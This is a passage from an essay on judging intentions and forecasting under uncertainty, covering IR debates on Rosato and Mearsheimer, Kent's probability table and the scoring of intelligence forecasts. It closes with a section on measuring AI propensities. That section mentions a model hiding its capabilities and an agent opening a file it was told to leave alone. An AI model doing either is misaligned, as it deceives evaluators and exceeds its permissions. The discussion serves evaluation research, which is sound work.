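The objection about democracy is weaker. Rosato says that democracies are no more peaceful than other states, but the usual claim is that they rarely fight each other, which could be true even if they often fought other states. On ideology, his main example is the First World War, in which he counts Germany as a liberal power at war with four others. That is debatable, because the Kaiser appointed the chancellor, whom parliament could not dismiss. John Owen, one of the optimists, argued in *Liberal Peace, Liberal War* (1997) that liberals trust the states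 they regard as liberal, so Germany counts against Owen's theory only if its enemies regarded it as liberal.

Rosato also asks too much of past conduct. If a state's record counted only while circumstances stayed the same, nobody could learn from experience. A state that has kept its treaties under four leaders, through a recession and a border dispute, has given better evidence than one that has kept them in a single quiet decade, because it kept them in more varied circumstances. Moscow's refusals to send troops in 1979 were poor evidence because the arguments behind them were weakening month by month, not merely because circumstances could change.

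Most of these objections show only that a piece of evidence is inconclusive. It may still be informative, and several such clues together might be more so. Suppose Lorne thinks Varda is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and then sees a clue that is one and a half times as likely to come from a peaceful Varda. The probability that Varda is peaceful rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Five such clues would raise it to about 88 per cent, provided they were independent, meaning that each would be just as informative even if Lorne had already seen the others.

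*Against Optimism*, a chapter of Rosato's book, considers this argument from multiple clues and rejects it. The argument is weak because the clues may not be independent. If the president of Varda has arranged all five to lull Lorne, together they may be worth no more than one, or nothing. In 1973, Egypt's annual exercise gave Israeli analysts a single innocent explanation for many separate troop movements. But a government can stage some kinds of evidence more easily than others. It controls its press statements completely, but has less control over its harvest and its generals' memoirs. A deception that has to cover more kinds of evidence takes more resources and is more likely to fail.

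### Intentions that do not exist yet

Rosato thinks that all the problems of reading present intentions "pale compared to" the problem of predicting future ones. New leaders come to power, and shifts in wealth, technology or alliances give existing leaders reasons to change their minds. Dale Copeland had earlier made a similar argument against Alexander Wendt. Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) argues that states create a shared culture through their dealings with one another, and that this culture determines whether they live in peace or conflict. Copeland's *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000) objects that Wendt neglects how uncertainty affects what states do. If a country can turn hostile for domestic reasons that no foreign diplomat controls, a prudent neighbour has to consider what that country could do after such a change, however friendly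 it is now.

Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) applies this worry to powerful states in decline. Such a state may trust its rival today but fear what the rival might do once it is stronger and has different leaders. It may even start a war while it can still win. Perfect knowledge of the rival's present plans would not remove this fear, because the fear is about decisions that nobody has made yet.

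This is the pessimists' best argument, but it does not follow that all future intentions are equally doubtful. An observer can sometimes predict a choice that nobody has made yet, as every analyst in Lorne could predict that Varda's president would keep his own capital. Wendt made a similar point in a 1995 article when he remarked that five hundred British nuclear weapons threatened the United States less than five North Korean ones. The governments that Britain and North Korea will have in thirty years are both mysteries, but few American officials would consider them equally likely to attack.

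A state also needs to predict a rival's intentions only as far ahead as its own preparations would take. If Varda would take three years to raise a larger army, and Lorne could fortify the valley in two, Lorne can wait and watch without knowing who will rule Varda in 2050. The declining power Copeland describes is the exception, because by the time it sees its rival turn hostile, it may be too weak to respond.

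### How sure is sure enough?

Owen and three other optimists, Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and Mark Haas, answered Rosato in letters in the winter of 2015/16, and he replied (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*). Haas and Owen emphasise what a state's domestic politics reveals to others, while Glaser and Kydd emphasise behaviour, including costly signals, which are acts that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. Mearsheimer denies that states can signal their intentions in any meaningful way.

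The theories of Glaser and Kydd imply an objection to the pessimists' standard, because they suggest that a government needs only a probability, not certainty, to choose its policy. Glaser's theory, as Copeland (2011) summarises it, treats a leader's uncertainty about an adversary's motives as a variable, alongside material power and the state's own motives. Policy should therefore change with the level of uncertainty. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats trust as an estimate of the probability that the other side would return cooperation instead of exploiting it. A state cooperates when that probability passes a threshold, which depends on what the state stands to gain and lose.

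In the border crisis, suppose Lorne can fortify the valley for 5 million crowns and would lose 100 million if Varda attacked while it was unfortified. If the fortress would prevent the whole loss, it is worth building whenever the chance of an attack exceeds a threshold of 5 per cent. Evidence that lowers the chance from 12 to 3 per cent should therefore change Lorne's policy, even though Lorne still doesn't know what Varda intends.

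Now suppose the attack would destroy Lorne as a state, a loss Lorne puts at 10 billion crowns. The same fortress is then worth building if the chance of an attack is above one in 2,000. No realistic evidence about a well-armed neighbour would bring the chance below that, so Lorne should build the fortress whatever its diplomats report. Mearsheimer assumes that states rank survival above every other goal, so he can accept that probabilities vary and still think the variation makes little difference.

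This calculation ignores how Varda might react to the fortress. Rosato himself warns that when uncertain states arm, they set off spirals that can end in war. If Varda's generals think the fortress is a base for an invasion, building it raises the chance of the attack it was meant to prevent. Lorne then faces a risk whether it builds or not, so it matters again if the chance of Varda attacking unprovoked is 1 per cent or 10.

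Rosato's 2014 article allows that evidence may reduce uncertainty about intentions, but only marginally. If he is right, thinking in probabilities doesn't help, because the evidence would hardly change them. This claim is more interesting than Mearsheimer's remark that states can never have "complete confidence", which optimists can accept without changing their position. Whether Rosato is right depends on how informative the evidence is, which logic alone cannot settle.

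His book looks for the answer in history. According to Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, a review of the book, Rosato picked five cases in which optimists should have felt most confident:

- Germany and Russia between 1871 and 1890;
- Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906;
- France and Germany in the 1920s;
- Japan and the United States in the same decade; and
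- the Soviet Union and the United States at the end of the Cold War.

In each case, he finds that the two governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and kept competing where they could. This is a fair way to choose cases, because a theory that holds in the cases that are hardest for it deserves some credit.

The British case shows what the method can miss. On Rosato's account, Britain stopped competing with the United States around 1900 because it lacked the resources, not because it trusted Washington. But a shortage of ships explains only why Britain had to stop competing with some rival, not why it chose the United States. Irfan notes that distance is part of the answer. A judgment about American intentions may be another part, since a government can be uncertain about all its rivals and still think one of them less dangerous.

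Irfan also asks whether intentions, which belong to individual minds, can belong to a state. Rosato usually writes as if a handful of leaders shared one plan. The three ministers on the Vardan council had no joint plan until they voted, so a rival's uncertainty about the council's plan would have been justified even if the ministers had kept nothing secret.

Uncertainty need not lead to competition either. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein argues that governments often cooperate with a rising power whose long-term intentions they cannot know, because confrontation would hurt them now, while the danger is distant and may never arrive. Leaders also have more urgent threats to deal with, and their uncertainty gives them an excuse to wait.

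American policy towards China fits this pattern. 9DASHLINE's *Shaping China's ambitions* points out that Mearsheimer mainly criticises Washington for engaging China instead of containing it under four administrations in a row. If the most powerful state in the world did the opposite of what his theory predicts for that long, the theory may need revision. If Mearsheimer answers that the United States made a mistake, then his theory is about what states should do under uncertainty, and he needs another one to explain what they actually do.

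### What leaders and analysts look at

Keren Yarhi-Milo, then at Princeton, asked what evidence governments use when they judge an adversary's intentions, a different question and one that researchers can answer from archives. Her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) develops the study, examining British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

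She sorted perceived intentions into three broad kinds. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power, an opportunistic one would like to but waits for an easy chance, and a status quo power wants only to keep its position. She then compared three accounts of how observers decide between them. They might look at the adversary's military strength, at acts that require real sacrifice, such as invading a country or signing an arms treaty, or at whatever their own beliefs and jobs led them to notice. For each account, she checked whether judgments changed when they should have if it were correct. She also checked what reasons people gave at the time, so as not to mistake a coincidence for a cause.

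The results favoured the account based on beliefs and jobs, which she calls selective attention. Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions of an adversary's tone of voice, manner and mood, and they trusted private assurances that were easy to give. Intelligence organisations mostly counted weapons. They had spent years learning to do so and had no comparable method for judging intentions. Turner, Carter's CIA director, later recalled deferring to the president on what Brezhnev would do, because Carter had met Brezhnev and he had not.

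Inferring intentions from weapons could also mislead. Yarhi-Milo found that American analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions in order to project future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those projections. Britain's Chiefs of Staff judged the danger of war largely by the progress of German rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Seven months later the British military attaché in Berlin, also reasoning from military efficiency, expected war in the autumn of 1939, and Germany invaded Poland that September. The Chiefs of Staff had judged Germany's readiness by their own standard, but Hitler decided what counted as ready.

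Leaders also disagreed about what the same events showed. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, did not think the invasion of Afghanistan showed that the Soviet Union was expansionist. Brzezinski had long been more suspicious, while Carter changed his mind drastically. Under Reagan, the defense secretary Caspar Weinberger still saw the Soviet Union as expansionist despite Gorbachev's major concessions. Reagan stopped seeing it that way, and his private meetings with Gorbachev had much to do with the change.

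These findings are a problem for both camps. The optimists' argument depends on observers reading a costly act in roughly the same way, and in these cases they often didn't. Mearsheimer's theory implies that leaders will assume the worst about a well-armed rival, but the leaders she studied saw judging intentions as central to their work and sometimes concluded that the rival was not so bad.

Neither camp can use her study to show that such judgments are usually right or wrong. She says she did not test their accuracy, because she would first have had to establish what Hitler and the Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were. In her cases, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, relied on his impressions of Hitler and was deceived, while Reagan judged Gorbachev the same way and was broadly right.

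The Politburo records allow a rough check on one of her cases. In 1979 Andropov and his colleagues talked mostly about the danger of losing a client state, which fits Vance's view better than the idea of a planned advance. But Vance already held that view before the invasion, and by Yarhi-Milo's account he never revised it in office. An observer who doesn't respond to evidence can still be right, so correct judgments are good evidence of skill only if they cover cases that differ from one another.

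### The argument over China

The dispute now centres on China. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, studied 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. They conclude that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with replacing the United States. They describe its aims as "unambiguous, enduring, and limited", and say it cares about its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign economic relations. Their position is nearly the opposite of Rosato's, because they treat a government's own words as good evidence of what it wants.

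Critics have attacked both the evidence and the conclusion. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article that defends taking Chinese statements seriously, quotes a former Pentagon official who asks when journals will stop inferring Chinese intentions from China's "own propaganda". That dismissal is too quick, because Xi also uses his speeches to tell a vast number of officials what he wants them to do. He would find it hard to pursue an aim for decades while telling all of them the opposite. He could more easily conceal a particular decision, such as the date of an attack, which only a few people need to know.

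In the summer of 2026, the journal published four letters about the article and its authors' reply (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*). Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object to counting words because Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms, so a search for the country's name will miss much of the hostility. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones is more sympathetic and calls the article a "much-needed challenge" to the prevailing view (Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*).

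Another criticism in the letters is that even if China's goals have not changed, it has become more willing to take risks as its power has grown. This is the more damaging criticism, because it would hold even if Kang and colleagues had read every speech correctly. A limited aim can still lead to war. China regards Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty, so an invasion would fit the list of limited aims and still overturn the regional order. Counting how often Xi mentions a goal is a poor way to measure how much China would risk for it.

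Mearsheimer is as confident about China as Kang and colleagues are, though he reaches the opposite conclusion. In 2014 he predicted that a richer China would try to dominate Asia and push the United States out of it. 9DASHLINE quotes a later essay in which he calls China "deeply committed to an expansionist agenda in East Asia". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that outsiders cannot know what leaders intend. He could reply that he infers China's conduct from its position in the world and doesn't need to know what its leaders think. But if that inference is sound, outsiders can know something about what China will intend before its future leaders do. His own forecasts meet the standard of likelihood that Glaser and Kydd use, but fall short of the certainty he requires of everyone else's.

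9DASHLINE takes a third view, that China's idea of its own goals is still "a work in progress". If so, both speeches and secret papers would show only what China's leaders want now, and the United States would be trying to discover an intention that its own policy is helping to shape.

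## Can a question with no answer yet be given a probability?

Kent could not tell whether the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia concerned a Soviet decision that was being kept secret or one that had not yet been made, but he thought its readers should be given the odds in either case. A planner deciding whether to help Yugoslavia needs to know how likely an attack is, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the phrase "a serious possibility" stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of his own board, all of whom had approved the wording. One had been thinking of odds of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

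The board had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on whether war was likely. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had really agreed on the earlier twenty-eight.

Ten years later a similar misunderstanding contributed to the Bay of Pigs landing, in which Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the sentence thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

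### Kent's table

Kent and a colleague on the board, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, tried to fix the meanings of such phrases. They first assigned odds to eleven expressions, but decided that their evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands between certainty and impossibility.

| Phrase | Chance | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
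| Certainty | 100% | None |
| Almost certain | 93% | About 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | About 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | About 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | About 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | About 5 points |
| Impossibility | 0% | None |

There are small gaps between the bands. A 15 per cent chance, for example, falls between "almost certainly not" and "probably not". But Kent mainly wanted writers and readers to mean roughly the same thing by "probable", and the table was good enough for that.

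He allowed one exception. If something important was neither certain nor impossible, and the estimators had no basis for giving odds, they should call it "possible" without a modifier. He hoped the word alone would prompt readers to make contingency plans. By this rule, "serious possibility" was a mistake because "serious" hints at odds without giving them.

Kent based the exception on the state of the evidence, not on whether the adversary has made a decision. It therefore doesn't necessarily cover mysteries, even though nobody can have direct evidence of a choice that hasn't been made. When he explained why evidence is often missing, he mentioned secret agreements and skilful deceptions, which conceal things that somebody knows. His briefing officer could say that the Blanks would "probably" lengthen their runway, even though they might not have decided to. So an estimator may be able to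 give odds on an unmade decision but not on a secret.

The word "possible" alone is little help to a government that has to act. Lorne should fortify its valley if the chance of a Vardan attack is above 5 per cent, and "possible" covers chances well below and well above that. Kent knew his readers would press for more. He describes officials who wanted estimates of the number and performance of China's long-range missiles several years ahead, and who threatened to ask someone less expert if his office refused. Sometimes the office gave in and called the result "assumptions" instead of an estimate. It once had to draw up tables showing how a country might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons not yet built. It overprinted the tables in red in case they became separated from their warnings.

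### What a perfect spy would leave uncertain

An estimator's odds usually reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty is doubt that could be removed by obtaining information that already exists, while irreducible uncertainty would remain even if the observer had all of that information. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) make a similar distinction in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*. They write that the state of Iran's nuclear programme was knowable in principle, although American agencies lacked the access to establish it. The outcome of the turmoil in Syria, by contrast, depended on too many things for anyone to foresee it exactly.

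Most questions about an adversary involve both kinds of doubt, and a little arithmetic can separate them. Suppose Lorne has not yet recruited its perfect spy. Its analysts think the president of Varda probably hasn't decided what to do about the valley. They also think he might reverse a decision or fail to carry it out.

| President's state of mind | Chance that this is his state of mind | Chance of attack if it is | Product |
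|---|---|---|---|
| Has decided to attack | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Has decided not to attack | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Adding the products gives a forecast of 0.395, or about 40 per cent.

Squared error is a common measure of how wrong a forecast turns out to be. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an attack counted as 1 and no attack as 0. If Varda attacks, the squared error is 0.605 squared, or 0.366. If it doesn't, the squared error is 0.395 squared, or 0.156. Weighting each by its probability gives an expected squared error of 0.239.

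Now the spy arrives and reports the president's state of mind. If he has decided to attack, the forecast becomes 0.9 and the expected error falls to 0.09. If he has decided not to, the forecast becomes 0.05 and the expected error is 0.0475. If he is undecided, the forecast becomes 0.4 and the expected error is 0.24. Before she reports, Lorne doesn't know which of these it will hear, so the value of hiring her depends on the weighted average:

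0.2 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.0475 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.152

Her report therefore cuts the expected error from 0.239 to 0.152, or by about 36 per cent.

Nearly four-fifths of the remaining error comes from the case where the president is undecided. The rest comes from decisions he might reverse or fail to carry out. If the spy reports that the president is undecided, the forecast moves only from 0.395 to 0.4, and Lorne can predict the attack no better than before. But squared error measures only the forecast's accuracy, so it leaves out the value of knowing that there is still time to influence him.

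Some of the remaining 0.152 is reducible, because the spy has so far reported only whether the president has decided. She also knows what his ministers tell him and how much fuel he has. Suppose an undecided president is equally likely to be leaning towards war, with a 0.7 chance of attacking, or towards talks, with a 0.1 chance. The average is still 0.4. But if the spy can tell which way he leans, the expected error in the undecided case falls from 0.24 to 0.15, and her reports now remove about 55 per cent of the original error. The irreducible error is what remains once she has reported everything relevant. No analyst can be sure of having reached that point, because there may be clues nobody has thought to look for.

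The spy's value also depends on when she reports. A year earlier, the president might have given the valley little thought. Suppose there was then a 90 per cent chance that he was undecided and a 5 per cent chance of each decision. With the same chances of attack as in the table, learning his state of mind would have cut the expected error by only about 8 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they show how to give a probability to a question with no answer yet, and how much a spy can improve that estimate.

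### Testing real forecasts

No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951, but this does not prove Kent wrong, because he had given that outcome a 35 per cent chance, and outcomes that likely are common. To test forecasters, researchers have to pool many forecasts. They check calibration, which is whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about seven times in ten, and discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't.

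Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, tested an unusually good set of forecasts, made by the 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts, though the finished reports left them out. Their reports from March 2005 to December 2011 contained 3,881 judgments, of which about 60 per cent were unconditional forecasts. Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts that had no number or no clear outcome, along with a few others, and scored the remaining 1,514. Two experts from outside the division checked what had happened. Some of the forecasts concerned choices that perhaps nobody had made yet. One gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would "make a strategic decision to launch an offensive war" within six months.

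The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of even odds 94 per cent of the time. Their average squared error, known as the Brier score, was 0.074. Someone who answered every question with the overall rate at which the events happened would have scored 0.240. On the researchers' measure of discrimination, the forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

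The perfect spy in Varda started from almost the same error, 0.239, and her first report reduced it only to 0.152. The Canadian analysts were surely not better informed than she was, but their questions were probably closer to settled, on average, than a decision a president may well not have made yet.

Their main fault was underconfidence, since they could tell likely events from unlikely ones better than their odds implied. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple rule would have corrected most of this by making the odds more extreme, for example by changing 7.5 in 10 to 9 in 10. The average gap between the odds and the actual frequencies would have fallen from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But the rule also turns 1 in 10 into zero, so the forecast about an offensive war would have become a flat statement that neither country would decide on one, and a reader might have stopped preparing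 for it. Mandel and Barnes warn against applying the correction to other organisations without studying their forecasts.

### Did the analysts have easy questions?

Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers suspected that easier questions explained part of this success. Weather forecasters get better scores in Phoenix, where the weather varies little, than in St Louis. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), they note that the Canadian analysts gave almost perfect answers to more than half of their questions, and that 96 per cent of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead. Many of Tetlock's experts had been forecasting five years ahead or more.

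Easy questions can make forecasters look more skilled than they are. Suppose Lorne's analysts answer one hard question, about the attack, with an expected error of 0.239, and nine easy ones, such as whether the president will give away his capital, with an error of 0.01 each. Their average is 0.033, which looks excellent but is almost no evidence of how well they understand the president. Easy questions can also inflate the measure of discrimination. If some have an obvious answer of yes and others an obvious answer of no, the analysts will explain nearly all the variation in outcomes with little effort.

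Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to sort the questions into easier and harder ones, and on both the analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. They scored 0.966 on the easier questions and 0.913 on the harder ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. They again found good calibration and some underconfidence, and they found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results.

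This weakens the objection but does not refute it. The experts judged difficulty after the event, when many outcomes look more obvious than they did beforehand. Tetlock and Mellers also ask what the harder questions were harder than, since the harder half of an easy set may still be easy. It would be more useful to sort the questions by whether anyone had already made the relevant decision when the analyst wrote. The analysts might have been excellent at inferring decisions already made and mediocre at predicting new ones, or good at both, and the overall score would not show which.

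The outcome may not show how hard a question was to forecast. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a forecast of whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If none occurs, the question may look easy in retrospect, although a single nervous junior officer could have set one off. A forecaster who put the chance at 20 per cent would score worse than one who put it at zero, but might still have understood the situation better.

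Officials do much worse when they answer alone and quickly. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges, who made 63,130 judgments. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 58 per cent of the time. They were similarly overconfident about present facts and future events.

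The Canadian analysts worked under different conditions. They could consult other experts, managers reviewed their forecasts, and they had to defend those forecasts under their own names. These differences may explain why they erred towards caution, but the choice of questions may also explain it. Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence, so it is at least partly curable.

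### The charge of false precision

Some critics think a number is misleading however well forecasters score on average, because each political event is unique. Nobody can rerun 1951 a hundred times to see how often the Soviet Union's satellites attack Yugoslavia. John Stuart Mill thought estimates of probability had no real value unless they rested on plenty of reliable data. John Maynard Keynes wrote of some uncertain matters that "we simply do not know". Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", agreed with the critics. According to *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on Kent's career, one complained that talk of 50-50 odds would make the CIA sound like a bookmaker's. Kent replied that he would "rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet". Another colleague accused him of giving language a "bogus precision".

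Friedman and colleagues tested part of this charge. If the difference between 60 and 70 per cent is only a matter of feeling, rounding both to the same figure should not make forecasts less accurate. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would explode a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers sorted the forecasts into bands, replaced each with the midpoint of its band, and worked out how much the Brier scores worsened on average.

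| Number of bands | Typical use | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Phrases such as "likely" | 1.9% worse | 0.5% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three | Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% worse | 5.9% worse | 236.1% worse |
| Two | "We judge that" | 31.4% worse | 15.0% worse | 562.0% worse |

The superforecasters were the top 2 per cent in each year. Their percentage losses look so large partly because their original errors were so small. If a forecaster says 98 per cent and the event happens, the squared error is 0.0004, but rounding the forecast to 75 per cent raises it to 0.0625. The superforecasters' median losses were smaller, but still 55 per cent with three bands and 142 per cent with two.

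Using Kent's table, with its five bands and two end points, would probably have made most of these forecasters only slightly less accurate. That supports his view that eleven phrases were too many for ordinary use. The best forecasters could have used all eleven, since on average they could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability.

However, the evidence covers only short-range forecasts, which the volunteers made on average 76 days before the question closed. The results did not depend on easy forecasts made just before the deadline, but they show little about a question such as what China will want in thirty years. A tournament of this size also cannot test very small probabilities. If an attack would destroy Lorne, its fortress is worth building when the chance of an attack is above one in 2,000. Two analysts who put that chance at one in 500 and one in 5,000 would recommend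 opposite policies, and a few hundred questions could not show which of them was better at judging such risks.

Friedman and Zeckhauser defend numbers on other grounds. They think an estimate should describe uncertainty accurately, whereas many agencies try to eliminate it. They object to judging analysts by a batting average, which counts how often they were right. Suppose an analyst in 2012 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Bashar al-Assad will still rule Syria at the end of the year. If she simply predicts that he will, her expected score is 0.6. If she splits her prediction 60 to 40 and is credited with the share she gave to the actual outcome, her expected score falls to 0.52, so she does better by hiding her doubts. Under the Brier score, in which lower is better, she does better to state them, because her expected score is 0.24 if she says 60 per cent and 0.40 if she claims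 certainty.

One answer to the charge of false precision is to report both the likelihood of an event and the analyst's confidence in that figure. Anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the figure.

This distinction is especially useful for telling reducible uncertainty from irreducible uncertainty. Before the spy arrives, Lorne's analysts should give a 40 per cent chance of attack with low confidence, because one stolen paper could move the estimate to 90 per cent or 5. If she reports that the president is undecided and leans neither way, they should still say 40 per cent, but with much higher confidence, because almost no further intelligence would change it. Lorne should collect more intelligence in the first case and turn to persuading the president in the second. Analysts who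 reported only "40 per cent" or "possible" would hide this difference.

American estimates rarely made this clear. Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found numerical odds in only 16. The 1990 estimate with four Soviet scenarios was the only one that gave numbers for more than two outcomes. A 2007 estimate on Iran opened by explaining the difference between likelihood and confidence, but then used "high confidence" to mean "very probable".

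Vague words have a worse fault than numbers. The critics are right that readers may mistake a number based on judgment for the output of a formula, but readers can fill vague words with their own opinions. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on an attempt to score worded reports, examines the numbers that readers assigned to them. Those numbers closely tracked the readers' own forecasts, so it is doubtful that they measured what the reports meant. Likewise, a policymaker who already expects war may take "serious possibility" to mean that war is likely.

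### When the forecast changes the outcome

A warning can prevent the event it predicts, as the spy's report of a Friday attack did, which makes it hard to give that event a probability. Suppose the president of Varda is undecided, with a 40 per cent chance of attacking if Lorne does nothing and a 10 per cent chance if it reinforces the valley. Lorne's government will send reinforcements if its analyst puts the chance of attack above 30 per cent. Any figure she reports above 30 per cent will therefore lower the chance to 10 per cent, while any other figure will leave it at 40. No single figure can be correct, so she has to give two forecasts, one for each thing her government might do.

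If Lorne scaled its response to her forecast, one figure might still be accurate. Suppose the chance of attack was 40 per cent without reinforcement, and each percentage point in her forecast prompted enough reinforcement to lower that chance by half a point. A forecast of about 27 per cent would then match the chance of attack, because the response would lower it by about 13 points. To find that figure, though, she would have to predict her own government's behaviour as well as Varda's.

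A forecast can damage the forecaster's record if it prompts people to prevent what it predicts. If the analyst warns ten times of a 40 per cent chance of attack, Lorne reinforces each time and only one attack comes, she will seem to have exaggerated the danger fourfold, even if every warning was accurate when she gave it. If Putin had called off his invasion in 2022 because the Americans had publicised it, the sceptics in Paris and Berlin would have seemed right. But if Varda mistakes the reinforcements for an invasion force and attacks first, the analyst will look prescient, even though her warning helped to start the war.

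Conditional forecasts avoid much of this unfairness but are harder to check. If Lorne reinforces the valley, nobody will observe what the president would have done if it had not, so one of the analyst's two forecasts can't be tested. Mandel and Barnes left conditional forecasts, 15 per cent of the judgments in their sample, out of their scores. The forecasts they did score, like those of the tournament volunteers, came from people watching mostly from outside, whose predictions probably had little effect on events. The analyst advises one side in the crisis, so those forecasters' good scores are weaker evidence of how accurate she can be.

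## Are an AI system's propensities fixed before it acts?

Once Lorne has reinforced the valley, nobody can find out what the president of Varda would have done if Lorne hadn't. Someone who studies an AI system can often test both cases. She can put the same system in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence of its instructions, and run it a thousand times more. Some of an AI system's future behaviour is a secret, already present in the machine and open to discovery, but much of it depends on things that haven't happened yet.

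A system's propensity is how likely it is to behave in a given way in a given kind of situation, which is different from whether it can. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) compare this distinction to the way people judge one another by intent as well as capability. They think testing capability alone is inadequate, partly because a model may hide what it can do or quickly learn to do more. The comparison with intent is useful but limited, because a system can have a propensity without having decided anything.

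### Weights, context and chance

Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. A model's behaviour depends partly on its weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model further, which in effect produces a new version.

The weights do nothing until the model receives a context, which consists of its instructions, documents, tools, memory and earlier steps. The computer uses the weights and the context to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. An agent, which is a model with tools such as an email account, acts by writing commands, and it generates them in the same way.

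A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each piece of text. At zero, the software always picks the most probable piece, so the same context should produce the same answer. At higher settings, two runs from the same context can differ by one early word and end in different actions.

Small chances also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance, at each step, of opening a file it was told to leave alone. If that chance stays the same and each step is independent, the probability that it opens the file at least once in 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Behaviour that is rare in tests on short tasks can therefore be common on long ones.

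### Three questions

Someone who asks whether an AI system will misbehave may be asking any of three things:

- How often does this model misbehave in this context?
- Which contexts will it meet?
- How will a version that nobody has trained yet behave?

A model's rate of misbehaviour in a given context resembles a secret, because once the weights, the context and the temperature are fixed, so is the rate, even if nobody has measured it. An unmeasured rate is like the amount of oil in an undrilled field, in that nobody can steal the figure but somebody could establish it. The developer can estimate the rate by running the model many times and counting. Even with the rate fixed, what the next run will do may still be open, because it depends on chance.

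That remaining chance matters less as the number of runs grows. If a forecaster knows that the model misbehaves at a rate of exactly 40 per cent, her expected squared error for a single run is 0.24, the same as for an undecided Vardan president with a 40 per cent chance of attacking. But if the model will meet the same context 10,000 times, she can be about 95 per cent sure that it will misbehave between 3,900 and 4,100 times. Lorne can't rely on such an average because it has to forecast a single decision by the president on Thursday.

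The contexts a model will encounter are partly a secret and partly a mystery. A developer's records may show what people asked the model to do last month, and a thief could copy them. They don't show which tools a company will connect to the model next year, or what an attacker will type after he learns which wording works, because those depend on choices people haven't made yet. Some contexts also depend on the model, because its own earlier steps become part of what it responds to.

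The behaviour of a future version is even more of a mystery. It depends on what text the developer trains it on, which answers the developer rewards and when training stops, and the developer may not have decided any of these. A rival could steal any plans the developer has made, but even a complete plan would not include the final weights, which do not exist until training ends.

The analogy with secrets and mysteries is strained in one respect, since nobody need be hiding a model's propensities. It is useful if it separates doubts that more testing could remove from doubts that no testing today could remove. Whether it does depends largely on how much a model's behaviour varies with context.

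### The mix of contexts

A model has an overall rate of misbehaviour only relative to some pattern of use. To find it, multiply the rate in each context by the share of use that the context makes up, and add the results:

overall rate = Σ (share of use in a context × rate in that context)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary runs and 40 per cent of runs in one rare context.

| Share of use in the rare context | Contribution of ordinary contexts | Contribution of the rare context | Overall rate |
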